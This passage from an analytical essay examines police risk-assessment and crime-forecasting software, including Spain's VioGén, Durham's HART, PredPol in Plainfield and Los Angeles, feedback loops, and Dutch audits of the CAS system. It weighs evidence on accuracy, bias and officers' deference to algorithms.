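Officers have nevertheless lowered a grade at least once. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm produced "low" and officers recorded "not appreciated". Either the rule that officers may only raise a grade did not yet apply, or it did not stop them. In September 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for the error in that assessment. Estévez Mendoza starts from this judgment in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* to ask whether such systems work.

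### The 95% figure

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers leave the grade unchanged in 95% of cases. It took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which Sánchez López (2019), in *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia*, identifies as an unpublished doctoral thesis. The ministry has revised the questionnaire several times since 2014, and the share of active cases with the lowest grade fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021. The 95% rate may not describe what officers do with the newer form.

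A New York Times investigation also put the acceptance rate at about 95%. The Malaysian newspaper The Star published it as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The match could mean that practice has been stable for a decade, or that both figures come from the same thesis.

Eticas concluded that officers delegated their judgement to the software and that VioGén was in practice an automated system. It also cites Estévez Mendoza's 2020 observation that officers relied more on the automatic grade when the pandemic increased their workload. That would be a sign of automation bias, since a heavier workload leaves officers less time to check the grade but does not make the software more accurate.

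Other explanations are possible. Officers decide which indicators to mark, so the software's grade already contains much of their judgement. Raising a grade also makes more work for colleagues, who have to carry out the protection measures each grade requires. When the measures exceed what a unit can provide, the officer has to record the problem in the system and notify someone with the power to assign more staff. An officer might therefore leave a grade unchanged even when they think a woman deserves more protection.

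In Madrid in 2022, police accepted the software's low risk grade for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody, and seven weeks later he killed her and then himself. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), from the same investigation, reports her case but also says the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. An accepted grade in a single case does not show whether the officers judged the risk to be low themselves or deferred to the software.

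### The external audit

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit from the inside. Eticas says the ministry received the idea well, but no such audit followed. In 2021 Eticas therefore began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived domestic violence. Without access to the software or its data, the auditors interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records of homicides.

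The interviews are most informative about how data enters the system. More than 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% said nobody had told them their grade. Eticas acknowledges that the women, who came through a support network, do not represent all victims. Still, their accounts suggest that an officer may be checking a grade that is based on poor answers.

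Eticas claims more from its analysis of homicides than the analysis supports. It found 126 women killed by a partner or former partner between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. It counted the 71 who had no protection order as cases that VioGén had wrongly graded as safe. But judges issue protection orders, and the records did not include VioGén grades.

The same problem affects the finding that women without children were "systematically assigned lower risk scores". In the records, 6 of 21 women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 women with children. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Even if the gap is real, court decisions could have caused it.

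The audit's strongest argument is Eticas's finding that outsiders had no official way to obtain VioGén's data, and that most research on the system was done by people who had worked on it or for the ministry or police. The ministry could check the disputed findings within days by comparing grades, changes to grades and later attacks for different groups of women.

### The ministry's position and later changes

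As far as is publicly known, the ministry has not replied to the audit in detail. According to Eticas, the ministry regards VioGén as a system that makes recommendations. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for officers from the ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, likewise describes the assessment as an estimate of probability meant to help the professional decide.

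The rules that took effect on 30 June 2025 and the new version of the software, VioGén-2, address some of the audit's criticisms, though the audit may not have prompted the changes. They abolish the "not appreciated" grade, so the lowest is now "low". Officers must tell each woman her grade and the most important indicators in her case. They must also complete the assessment before she leaves the police station, but can redo it for up to 72 hours as they learn more.

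Under the new rules, officers can still raise the automatic grade but not lower it, and they may raise it only at the end of the assessment, after seeing it. Any independent opinion an officer had formed is therefore recorded only if it leads to a change in the grade.

The judge Victoria Rosell, a former government delegate on gender violence, told the New York Times that VioGén could be more accurate if it drew on more government databases. López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the system in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were graded high or extreme.

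That share is about the same as the national figure of 0.85% for 2021. It also understates how many women ever receive a high grade, because it counts only the cases active on one day. Police reassess high and extreme cases within days, so many may soon move to a lower grade, while low-risk cases can stay open for months.

The number of active VioGén cases has grown from about 69,000 at the end of 2021 to 106,992 (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). In November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to disclose the technical faults in both versions of the system (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). The ministry has analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors. The next government will have to introduce it, according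 to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

### Officers and software grading the same suspects in Durham

Police in Durham, in north-east England, collected something close to the missing opinion. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) graded arrested people's risk of reoffending as high, moderate or low. It was meant to help custody officers, who are responsible for people held at a police station, decide what to do with a suspect. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* explains that a moderate grade made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered support as an alternative to prosecution.

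In a two-year pilot, custody officers and HART each graded the same suspects. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART was slightly more accurate overall. Their similar accuracy does not show how often they agreed, because two graders who are each right in 60 of 100 cases might agree on all 100 or on as few as 20.

The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* quotes the force's head of criminal justice as saying that HART did not affect custody sergeants' decisions during its trial. The pilot can therefore show how often officers and software independently reached the same grade, but not how often officers would have changed their grade to match HART's. To measure that, Durham would have had to show them HART's grade and ask whether they wanted to change their own.

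HART's designers also built it to place people in a higher risk grade when in doubt. Some disagreements between officers and the software would therefore reflect a difference in policy about which mistakes are worse. A custody officer who gave lower grades might have assessed the suspects just as well but worried less about missing a dangerous one.

### Why an override rate alone says little

Suppose officers change 50 of 1,000 grades, an override rate of 5%. How often they gave way depends on how often their own view differed from the software's:

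share of disagreements in which officers gave way = (disagreements − changes) / disagreements

The formula assumes that officers change a grade only when their own view differed from it.

| Cases in which the officer's first view differed | Grades changed | Cases in which the officer gave way | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 300 | 50 | 250 | 83% |

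In the first row, officers never gave way, and the software's output matched their own judgement most of the time. In the last row, they gave way in five out of six disagreements. A force that publishes only the 5% override rate therefore doesn't show whether its officers are attentive or deferential, although laws that require human oversight depend on that difference.

A rule like Spain's, which lets officers raise the software's grade but not lower it, makes the rate even harder to interpret. Suppose that in 200 of the 300 disagreements the officer thought the risk was lower than the software's grade, but had to accept the grade because of the rule. In the other 100 cases the officer could raise the grade, and did so in 50. The officers then accepted the software's grade in half of the cases where they had a choice.

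Officers can also change the grade without overriding the software. If a case falls just below a threshold, marking one more indicator may lift it into the next grade. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger might go back and mark an indicator they had been unsure about. The record would show that the officer accepted the software's grade, even though they had in effect changed it.

### Recording the officer's judgement first

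A force could fix most of this by having the officer interview the victim, enter their own grade and lock it before the software displays its grade. The officer would then enter a final grade. With all three grades on record, analysts could count the disagreements and see how often the officer moved towards the software. They would also need earlier versions of each completed questionnaire to see whether officers had changed their answers after seeing the software's grade.

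The extra time would be modest. VioGén has handled an average of about 400,000 assessments a year since 2007. One more minute per assessment would add nearly 7,000 hours a year, the work of about four full-time officers. If officers also wrote down their reasons and needed five extra minutes instead of one, the added work would require about twenty full-time officers.

A sample would take much less work. If a force chose 2,000 assessments at random and officers disagreed with the software in 30% of them, it would have 600 disagreements, enough to estimate how often officers defer to the software to within about four percentage points. The force could also compare these cases with the rest to check whether having to commit to a grade makes officers think harder or defend their first opinion more stubbornly.

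The greater drawback may be legal and personal. If an officer first wrote "high", then accepted "low", and the man killed the woman, the first entry would become evidence against the officer and the ministry. Officers might protect themselves by always writing a high first grade, or learn to predict the software's grade and write that. A force could reduce the temptation by using the first grades only for research, but a court might still demand them.

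The three grades would show how often officers defer to the software, but not whether they should. To find that out, analysts would need to compare later attacks in cases where the officer and the software disagreed, allowing for attacks that protection prevented. The comparison is worth attempting because officers' own judgement may be as poor as it was in the English studies of domestic abuse.

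## Disputes over what a forecast means

People can accept the same forecast and still disagree about what it means. They may dispute how likely a crime is in a flagged cell, whether police records measure crime at all, the settings behind a map, or the purpose of the patrols that follow it. These disputes are easy to confuse. For example, Dutch analysts objected to how data scientists timed burglaries, and a more powerful model using the same times would not have resolved their objection.

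### A seismologist tests the aftershock method

PredPol's founders adapted their model from earthquake research, particularly an algorithm by David Marsan, a seismologist at the University of Savoie in France. The company kept its source code secret, so the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid asked Marsan to run the method on crime data. Marsan used public records from Chicago that PredPol's researchers had also analysed. He reached a more cautious conclusion than they had, according to Benbouzid's *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*.

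In Marsan's best version of the model for Chicago, the temporary extra risk after each recent crime contributed only 1.7%. He doubted that such a model could do better than a simple hot spot map, which already shows the lasting background risk.

If the temporary part of the risk is small, a new burglary would mostly reorder cells that were already close together in the ranking. As a rough calculation, if 1.7% of burglaries are aftershocks, each burglary sets off 0.017 others on average. A cell that averages one burglary a year has a background risk of about 0.019 a week. Even if all the extra risk from a new burglary there fell on the same cell within a week, its risk would rise only to 0.036. A cell that averages two burglaries a year has a risk of 0.038 every week, so it would still rank higher.

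George Mohler, PredPol's co-founder, replied to Marsan by email in September 2015. He wrote that each crime had triggered an average of 0 to 0.5 further crimes, depending on the city and the type of crime. At 0.5, the same burglary would raise the cell's risk from 0.019 to about 0.52 and move it to the top of the list. Mohler accepted that a simpler model might perform better in some places. He also suggested that Marsan's version, with more than 30 parameters, might be fitting chance patterns in the data.

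Marsan's second objection was that Chicago's burglaries followed a different pattern in 2015 than in 2014, which limits what any model can learn from the past. Mohler agreed that this was important and said his team had tried to deal with it by letting the background risk change over time. Marsan thought this improved the fit without explaining anything. He would have asked the Chicago police whether they had changed how they counted burglaries or how they patrolled.

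Benbouzid traces the disagreement to what each side wanted from a model. Marsan wanted to understand how one event triggers another, while PredPol's researchers wanted to capture as many crimes as possible in the flagged cells. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a false earthquake alarm can empty a city while a false burglary forecast changes little in how police work. Sean Malinowski, the first Los Angeles police captain to try PredPol, told Benbouzid that "if honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control."

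PredPol's forecasts could still have been accurate despite Marsan's result, because a map of lasting hot spots can capture a lot of crime. But the result casts doubt on the company's slogan, "More Than a Hotspot Tool", and on whether a police force should pay for what a spreadsheet can do. In the Los Angeles trial, the model flagged mostly the same cells from one day to the next, which fits Marsan's view. However, he spent only two or three weeks on data from one city, and he measured the share of aftershocks rather than comparing hit rates. Researchers in Pittsburgh did compare hit rates and found that a 12-month count beat a basic aftershock model.

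### What chance would have given in Plainfield

The best-known figure on the accuracy of PredPol, later called Geolitica, comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup, an American news organisation, compared 23,631 of the company's forecasts from 2018 with crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a crime of the right type in the right place and shift, a success rate below half a percent (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

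Plainfield was a good place for this test because its police had hardly used the software. Officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations, apparently by coincidence, and the journalists left those out of the test. Patrols therefore cannot have prevented the forecast crimes that did not occur.

A success rate means little without knowing what random forecasts would have achieved. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives most of the numbers needed to work this out. The journalists counted a match if the crime fell within a box 600 feet on a side, slightly larger than PredPol's own. Plainfield covers 5.96 square miles, or about 462 such boxes. The analysis covered 297 days, and each forecast applied to a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, or 0.47 of a day. Police recorded 139 robberies and serious assaults, so for a random box and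 shift:

chance of a match = 139 / (462 × 297) × 0.47 = about 0.05%

| | Robbery and serious assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Matches | 32 (0.56%) | 8 (0.08%) |
| Matches expected by chance | 2.7 (0.05%) | 4.0 (0.04%) |
| Matches compared with chance | about 12 times | about 2 times |

Some of the robbery and assault forecasts overlapped, so their 32 matches involved only 20 different crimes. But those 20 were 14% of all such crimes, and the forecasts covered at most 2% of the city's area and hours, so they did at least seven times better than chance. The burglary forecasts were much weaker, since random forecasts would produce eight or more matches about one time in twenty.

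The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". This comparison is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. The success rate was also bound to be low because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city with roughly one relevant crime a day. If each of the 139 robberies and assaults had matched one forecast, the success rate would still have been 2.4%.

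Still, such forecasts would have been of little use for catching anyone. An officer would have had to visit about 180 flagged boxes to find one where a robbery or assault happened during the shift. If each visit lasted 20 minutes at a random time in the shift, the officer would have been present for such a crime about once in 6,000 visits. Patrols might still have deterred crime, but Plainfield's police never tested this.

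Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that the department had wanted to reduce crime more effectively. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," he said, and he said the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme. The software's first year cost $20,500. A retired sergeant had given a more favourable account on the company's website, praising a forecast that came within ten feet of a restaurant robbery, but Guarino did not know of the incident.

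Geolitica did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, said it had not bought the forecasting code. When police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software earlier, Geolitica warned them that it might not work well in places with little crime. This defence is plausible for Plainfield too, but it does not explain why Geolitica sold forecasts there.

The Markup did not compare the forecasts with a simple hot spot map. A map of the previous year's robberies might have predicted at least as many crimes as the software, so the analysis cannot show whether a Plainfield analyst would have done better.

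### How smoothing changes which streets look dangerous

A heat map's bandwidth sets how far the influence of each past crime reaches, so changing it can change which of two streets looks more dangerous.

Suppose three burglaries happened at one address on Mill Street. Another six happened around Park Street, each 200 metres from its centre, with none on the street itself. The two streets are too far apart to affect each other. The kernel density formula gives these scores for the address on Mill Street and the centre of Park Street:

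| Bandwidth | Mill Street | Park Street | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 3.0 | 0.8 | Mill Street |
| 200 metres | 3.0 | 3.6 | Park Street |
| 400 metres | 3.0 | 5.3 | Park Street |

A Park Street resident could fairly object that the street has had no burglaries, and an analyst could fairly reply that burglars are active all around it. The narrow setting would suit an adviser visiting the burgled address to improve its locks, while the wider ones might suit a patrol car covering the whole neighbourhood.

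Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, studied how people deal with these choices. They built an adjustable heat map of crime in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and tried it with 60 people in 2019: 39 residents, 14 people who worked with software or data, and seven police employees with experience of crime mapping. Users could choose from four bandwidths (the widest four times the narrowest), four shapes for the smoothing curve and three ways of measuring distance, so one month of crime data could produce 48 different maps.

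Residents and technical participants tried different settings, but none of the police employees did. They studied the first map closely and compared it with what they knew of particular junctions and roads. One who had experience of such software said the default settings usually gave "satisfactory outcomes". Haque and colleagues call this reliance on the first map anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. The police employees may also have seen no reason to change a familiar kind of map, and seven people are too few to represent a profession. Still, if crime analysts also keep the default settings, the developer's choice of those settings determines which map patrols receive.

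The participants also estimated the lowest and highest number of hot spots on three maps. In their main text, Haque and colleagues say that the police significantly overestimated the number and that the other two groups came much closer. The figures in their appendix contradict this. On average, the lowest estimate exceeded the number the researchers considered correct by 9 among residents, 13 among police and 16 among technical participants. The highest estimates followed the same order. No map has a true number of hot spots, because blurred clusters merge or separate as the bandwidth changes.

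Participants then placed five circles on the map, each showing the area one patrol car could cover. Most residents and technical participants spread them out so that more neighbourhoods would see police. The police put them closer together so that officers could reach each other quickly if they needed help. Everyone was looking at the same hot spots, so they disagreed about what patrols should achieve.

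### Whether records show crime or police activity

A police employee in Milwaukee worried about what goes into the records. Residents sometimes reported a "suspicious" person but could give no reason, which the employee said usually meant the person was "walking while black". Officers had to respond anyway. A model that counts such calls treats the caller's suspicion as evidence of risk.

Earthquake researchers have more complete records than police do. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why the aftershock method suits earthquakes better than crime: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police have no equivalent instrument, so they learn about burglaries mostly from victims and about drug possession mostly by searching people.

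In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's residents. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

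Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey indicated similar drug use. In another simulation, they assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra records went into the next day's forecast, and the algorithm concentrated more and more of the expected crime in the cells it was already flagging.

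Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a strong answer to anyone who thought the Oakland map showed PredPol's actual patrols. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that drugs were only a test case. Health surveys provide a separate estimate of drug use, but no comparable source exists for most other crimes.

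Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum pointed out that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. The simulated loop starts from the police records, so it does not depend on the survey, but it does rely on the 20% figure, which was an assumption rather than a measurement of what Oakland's officers would have found.

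For most crimes, residents supply far more of the data than patrols do. Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). This limits how much patrols can distort a burglary forecast, but victims don't report every crime. In a simulation of Bogotá, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found that models flagged too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime. Residents of those districts would get too little protection, which is the opposite of the problem in Oakland.

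### A feedback loop in numbers

A feedback loop can develop even if officers accurately record every crime they find and treat all areas alike. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this with a simple model of two areas. Each day an officer visits one area, chosen at random with a probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that area's record, which makes the area more likely to be visited next.

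In one example, an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance on a visit to area B. In the long run, the officer goes only to area B.

In a simplified example, a police force makes 1,000 patrols per round, starting with 500 in each of two areas, A and B. It then divides each round's patrols in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round. In round 1, officers find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so B gets 52.4% of the patrols in round 2, which matches its share of the crime. In round 2, officers find more crime in B both because it has slightly more crime and because more patrols are there, so B's share of the patrols in round 3 is larger than its share of the crime.

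| Round | Share of patrols in area B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% |
| 11 | 72.2% |
| 21 | 87.1% |
| 51 | 99.2% |

This version discards everything before the latest round, which speeds up the loop. The original model keeps all old records, so the change is far slower. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, their combined record has to grow to nearly 13 times its original size before B's expected share reaches even 56%. A system that trains on a short period of recent data is therefore at greater risk than one that trains on a longer period.

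If the two areas have equal crime rates, the model does not tend to shift patrols towards either one, so it does not correct an imbalance in the original records. An area with 60% of those records will keep about 60% of the patrols on average, even though it has only half the crime.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues applied their model to two Oakland areas where the correct split, based on estimated drug use, would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending all patrols to the first area. When residents' reports had equal weight, their formula put that area's share at 59.9%, about three percentage points too high. However, the researchers assumed that residents report crime equally well in both areas. When they ran PredPol's algorithm,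 its forecasts varied widely between simulations and still seemed prone to the loop.

One proposed repair does not require access to the software's code. The police force discards some records of crimes that officers discover, and discards a larger share where it patrols more. Suppose two areas, A and B, have the same crime rate, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each and matches their equal crime rates. This method requires the force to record whether an officer or a resident discovered each crime.

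The model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, as they appeared to do in Pittsburgh, more patrols in area B could reduce recorded crime there and slow or even reverse the loop.

Ordinary hot spot maps can create the same loop, since they use the same records. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Forecasting software was more accurate than hot spot policing and, on average, less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. A force would therefore need to simulate its own city and crime types before assuming which residents the loop would affect.

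### What the Los Angeles arrests can show

PredPol's co-founders answered the simulations with data from real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from the Los Angeles trial. They found that the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the model's map and days with an analyst's map, either across whole police divisions or within the flagged cells.

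Arrests within the flagged cells nearly doubled when the cells came from the model, although total arrests in each division stayed about the same.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' cells | Arrests in model's cells | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

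Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's greater accuracy, since its cells contained more crime. Arrests per crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not make officers quicker to arrest people for a given amount of recorded crime.

It is weaker evidence about race, because the flagged cells saw few arrests. In Southwest, police arrested 71 Black people and six white people in the analysts' cells, and 158 Black people and six white people in the model's cells. Black people made up 70% of all arrests in the analysts' cells and 76% in the model's. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it could also be real. Jabri's study of another police force, which compared individual cells, found signs of a racial difference.

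The trial could not detect existing bias. If analysts and the model sent officers to the same overpoliced neighbourhoods, arrests would look alike whichever of them directed patrols that day. The researchers acknowledge this and their lack of data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They expected that results might differ if a force used the model for crimes that officers find at their own discretion.

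The trial also does not rule out a feedback loop. Patrols used either the analyst's map or the model's, chosen at random each day, but both maps were based on the same crime records. If patrols on a model day added to those records, they could influence the analyst's next map as well as the model's, so comparing the two kinds of day would miss much of the effect.

Lum and Isaac asked whether forecasts based on Oakland police records would send patrols to the wrong places, while Brantingham and colleagues asked whether Los Angeles officers arrested different people when a model produced the map. The Oakland records could be badly skewed even if using the model did not change who was arrested in Los Angeles.

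### Which disputes more data could settle

The disagreement between Marsan and Mohler is one of the easiest to resolve. In each city, researchers could run the full model and a simple count on the same past crimes, have each flag the same number of cells, and compare their hit rates in later weeks. Plainfield needs the same comparison, which would require crime records from before the forecasts began. Researchers can also test bandwidths this way and show a commander how much accuracy the forecasts would lose with a different setting.

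To detect a feedback loop, police could send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what officers find there with the forecasts. Smaller differences take more visits to detect. A force could reliably distinguish a 10% chance of finding a crime from a 20% chance with about 200 visits to each area, but would need nearly 15,000 visits to each to distinguish 10% from 11%.

Unreported crime is harder to measure. National surveys ask people about crimes they did not report, but seldom have enough respondents to describe a single neighbourhood. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of unreported crime. Such a pattern could help police decide where to look more closely. A local victim survey would provide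 better evidence, but it would cost more, and some people might still conceal what had happened.

### Disputes about what police are for

In the two-area model, Ensign and colleagues call it a failure when every patrol goes to area B, because they want each area to receive police in proportion to its crime. A commander who only wanted officers to find as many crimes as possible would send all 1,000 patrols to B, where they would find 110 crimes, compared with about 105 under the proportional split. Nobody would then notice if crime later rose in A. But even if they knew both crime rates perfectly, the commander and the researchers would send the patrols to different places.

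According to Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021), a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that the company's software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team found a way to reduce these disparities, though it made the software somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive said the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

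That argument treats patrols as a service that people should get more of if they live with more crime. Critics see patrols at least partly as a burden, because they also bring stops, searches and sometimes force. Gizmodo and The Markup examined 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties and found that they were concentrated in areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. The analysis shows who would have received the patrols, but not whether they needed or wanted them. Surveys could show what residents want, but someone would still have to decide what to do if burglary victims wanted more patrols and their teenage neighbours, whom officers kept stopping, wanted fewer.

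The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what police do in the places a forecast flags. A force that offers advice on locks can tolerate many more than one that stops and searches people in every flagged cell. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had favourably reviewed an early paper on PredPol's method, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime can do harm as well as waste time.

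A forecast can also guide responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers matched crime data with land-use data and found that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

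## Official audits and the rules they apply

Official auditors can inspect code, databases and internal emails that police do not normally show outsiders. Auditors in the Netherlands, Los Angeles and Chicago used this access to examine crime forecasting systems, but they differed in how far they traced the use of forecasts after the software produced them.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

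The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers software for tasks such as addressing traffic fines, awarding housing benefit and checking passport photographs. Six of the nine algorithms, including the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), did not meet the auditors' basic requirements. The auditors had chosen algorithms that affect many people and that they thought organisations were most likely to use carelessly, so the results are not representative of Dutch government algorithms in general.

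The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), sets out the test. It has questions on governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles such as fairness running through all four. The auditors scored an algorithm in three steps:

1. They rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or not effective, based on documents and interviews.
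2. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it.
3. They failed the algorithm if a high risk remained on any of the most important elements.

The auditors checked how the police managed the risks of CAS. They asked whether an organisation measured the quality of its forecasts, but they did not test how well CAS forecast crime.

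The police had not checked the model or its data for bias, which the auditors defined as unwanted systematic errors in the results, for everyone or for particular groups. They had also not assessed the system's effects on privacy and could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Of the nine organisations, only the police had collected more data than they needed, including people's nationality, which they did not use in the calculations.

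The auditors did not find that CAS discriminated. The model contained no variables such as nationality, but it was trained on past crime records, which could have distorted the forecasts if police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Nobody could rule this out, because the police had not checked for it.

The auditors studied how staff used an algorithm's output in only one of the nine cases, a model that screened businesses' applications for Covid support. It approved low-risk applications automatically and passed the rest to an official, with advice on what to check. Only an official could reject an application. The auditors did not study how staff used CAS, so they could not have discovered that intelligence officers at one station had been replacing its forecasts with their own recommendations.

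### The minister's objections

The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the findings and asked the ministries' experts whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the police's response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

The justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), defended the police in *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*. She told parliament that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. The test has more than 55 questions, so even if some did not apply to CAS, there could still be many gaps.

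She also pointed out that the justice inspectorate had read the system's code in 2021 and found it clear. The inspectorate gave no opinion on the auditors' concerns, and clear code can still produce biased forecasts from biased records. The minister accepted that she could not rule out indirect discrimination and asked the police to check for bias again.

In a second set of answers that November, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Rekenkamer waarschuwt voor mogelijke 'vooringenomenheid bij politie-algoritmes'*, objected that the auditors had tested CAS against the EU's general data protection regulation, when a separate Dutch act governs police data. The police had concluded that they did not need a privacy impact assessment under that act, partly because CAS had been in use for ten years and so was not a new technology. But in June the minister had dated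 its development to 2014, and the Algorithm Register gives October 2015 as the start of its use.

The objection may be sound for the privacy findings, but it is weaker on the lack of a bias check, because the police could have compared the system's results for different neighbourhoods under either law.

The minister's best argument was that CAS was unlikely to create a feedback loop. It relied mainly on reports from residents, not on what officers found on patrol, so extra patrols in an area would add little to the data for the next forecast. The argument is strong for burglary, which 160 police teams used CAS to forecast. But 71 teams also used CAS for nuisance by young people, and reports of nuisance depend on whom residents find annoying. The minister acknowledged that residents' reports could contain bias.

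Members of parliament also asked whether a person always checked the forecasts and had the final say. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius answered that staff assessed whether the weekly forecasts were relevant and correct, and that teams combined them with other intelligence to choose their strategy and brief officers. She did not say how often staff changed or rejected a forecast.

### Why the Dutch police withdrew the system

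The police quietly phased out CAS from 1 December 2025 after an internal evaluation, and the newspaper NRC reported it the following February. The justice minister explained the decision on 30 March 2026 in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'* (Van Weel, 2026), writing that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The police had begun to review their algorithms more systematically about 18 months earlier. They found that the criteria they had set for CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than the system was worth.

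A member of parliament had asked whether CAS ever had clear goals and measurable criteria for success. Van Weel replied that the results of prevention are hard to measure. That is true, but at any time in ten years the police could have withheld some forecasts at random and compared crime in those cells with crime in the cells they patrolled, as researchers did in Pittsburgh.

Another question was how many people the police had stopped or approached without concrete suspicion, only because they were in a high-risk area. Van Weel gave no number. He said the forecasts never concerned a person or group, any check on an individual needs its own legal basis, and additional information and human judgement always came before a deployment. He also said the forecasts might have led to more intensive policing of some neighbourhoods.

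The claim about human judgement fits the fieldwork at one Dutch station, but an intelligence officer exercises some judgement whether copying every forecast into a briefing or replacing them all. Parliament therefore could not tell from the answer whether staff had corrected the software, deferred to it or set it aside.

The police had already given up a person-based system, RTI-G, for a similar reason. The algorithm dated from 2014 and estimated who would become violent. NL Times (2023) reported that the police had planned to re-examine its validity but withdrew it instead because they doubted that it was useful.

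### Los Angeles: who chose the names and where the cars went

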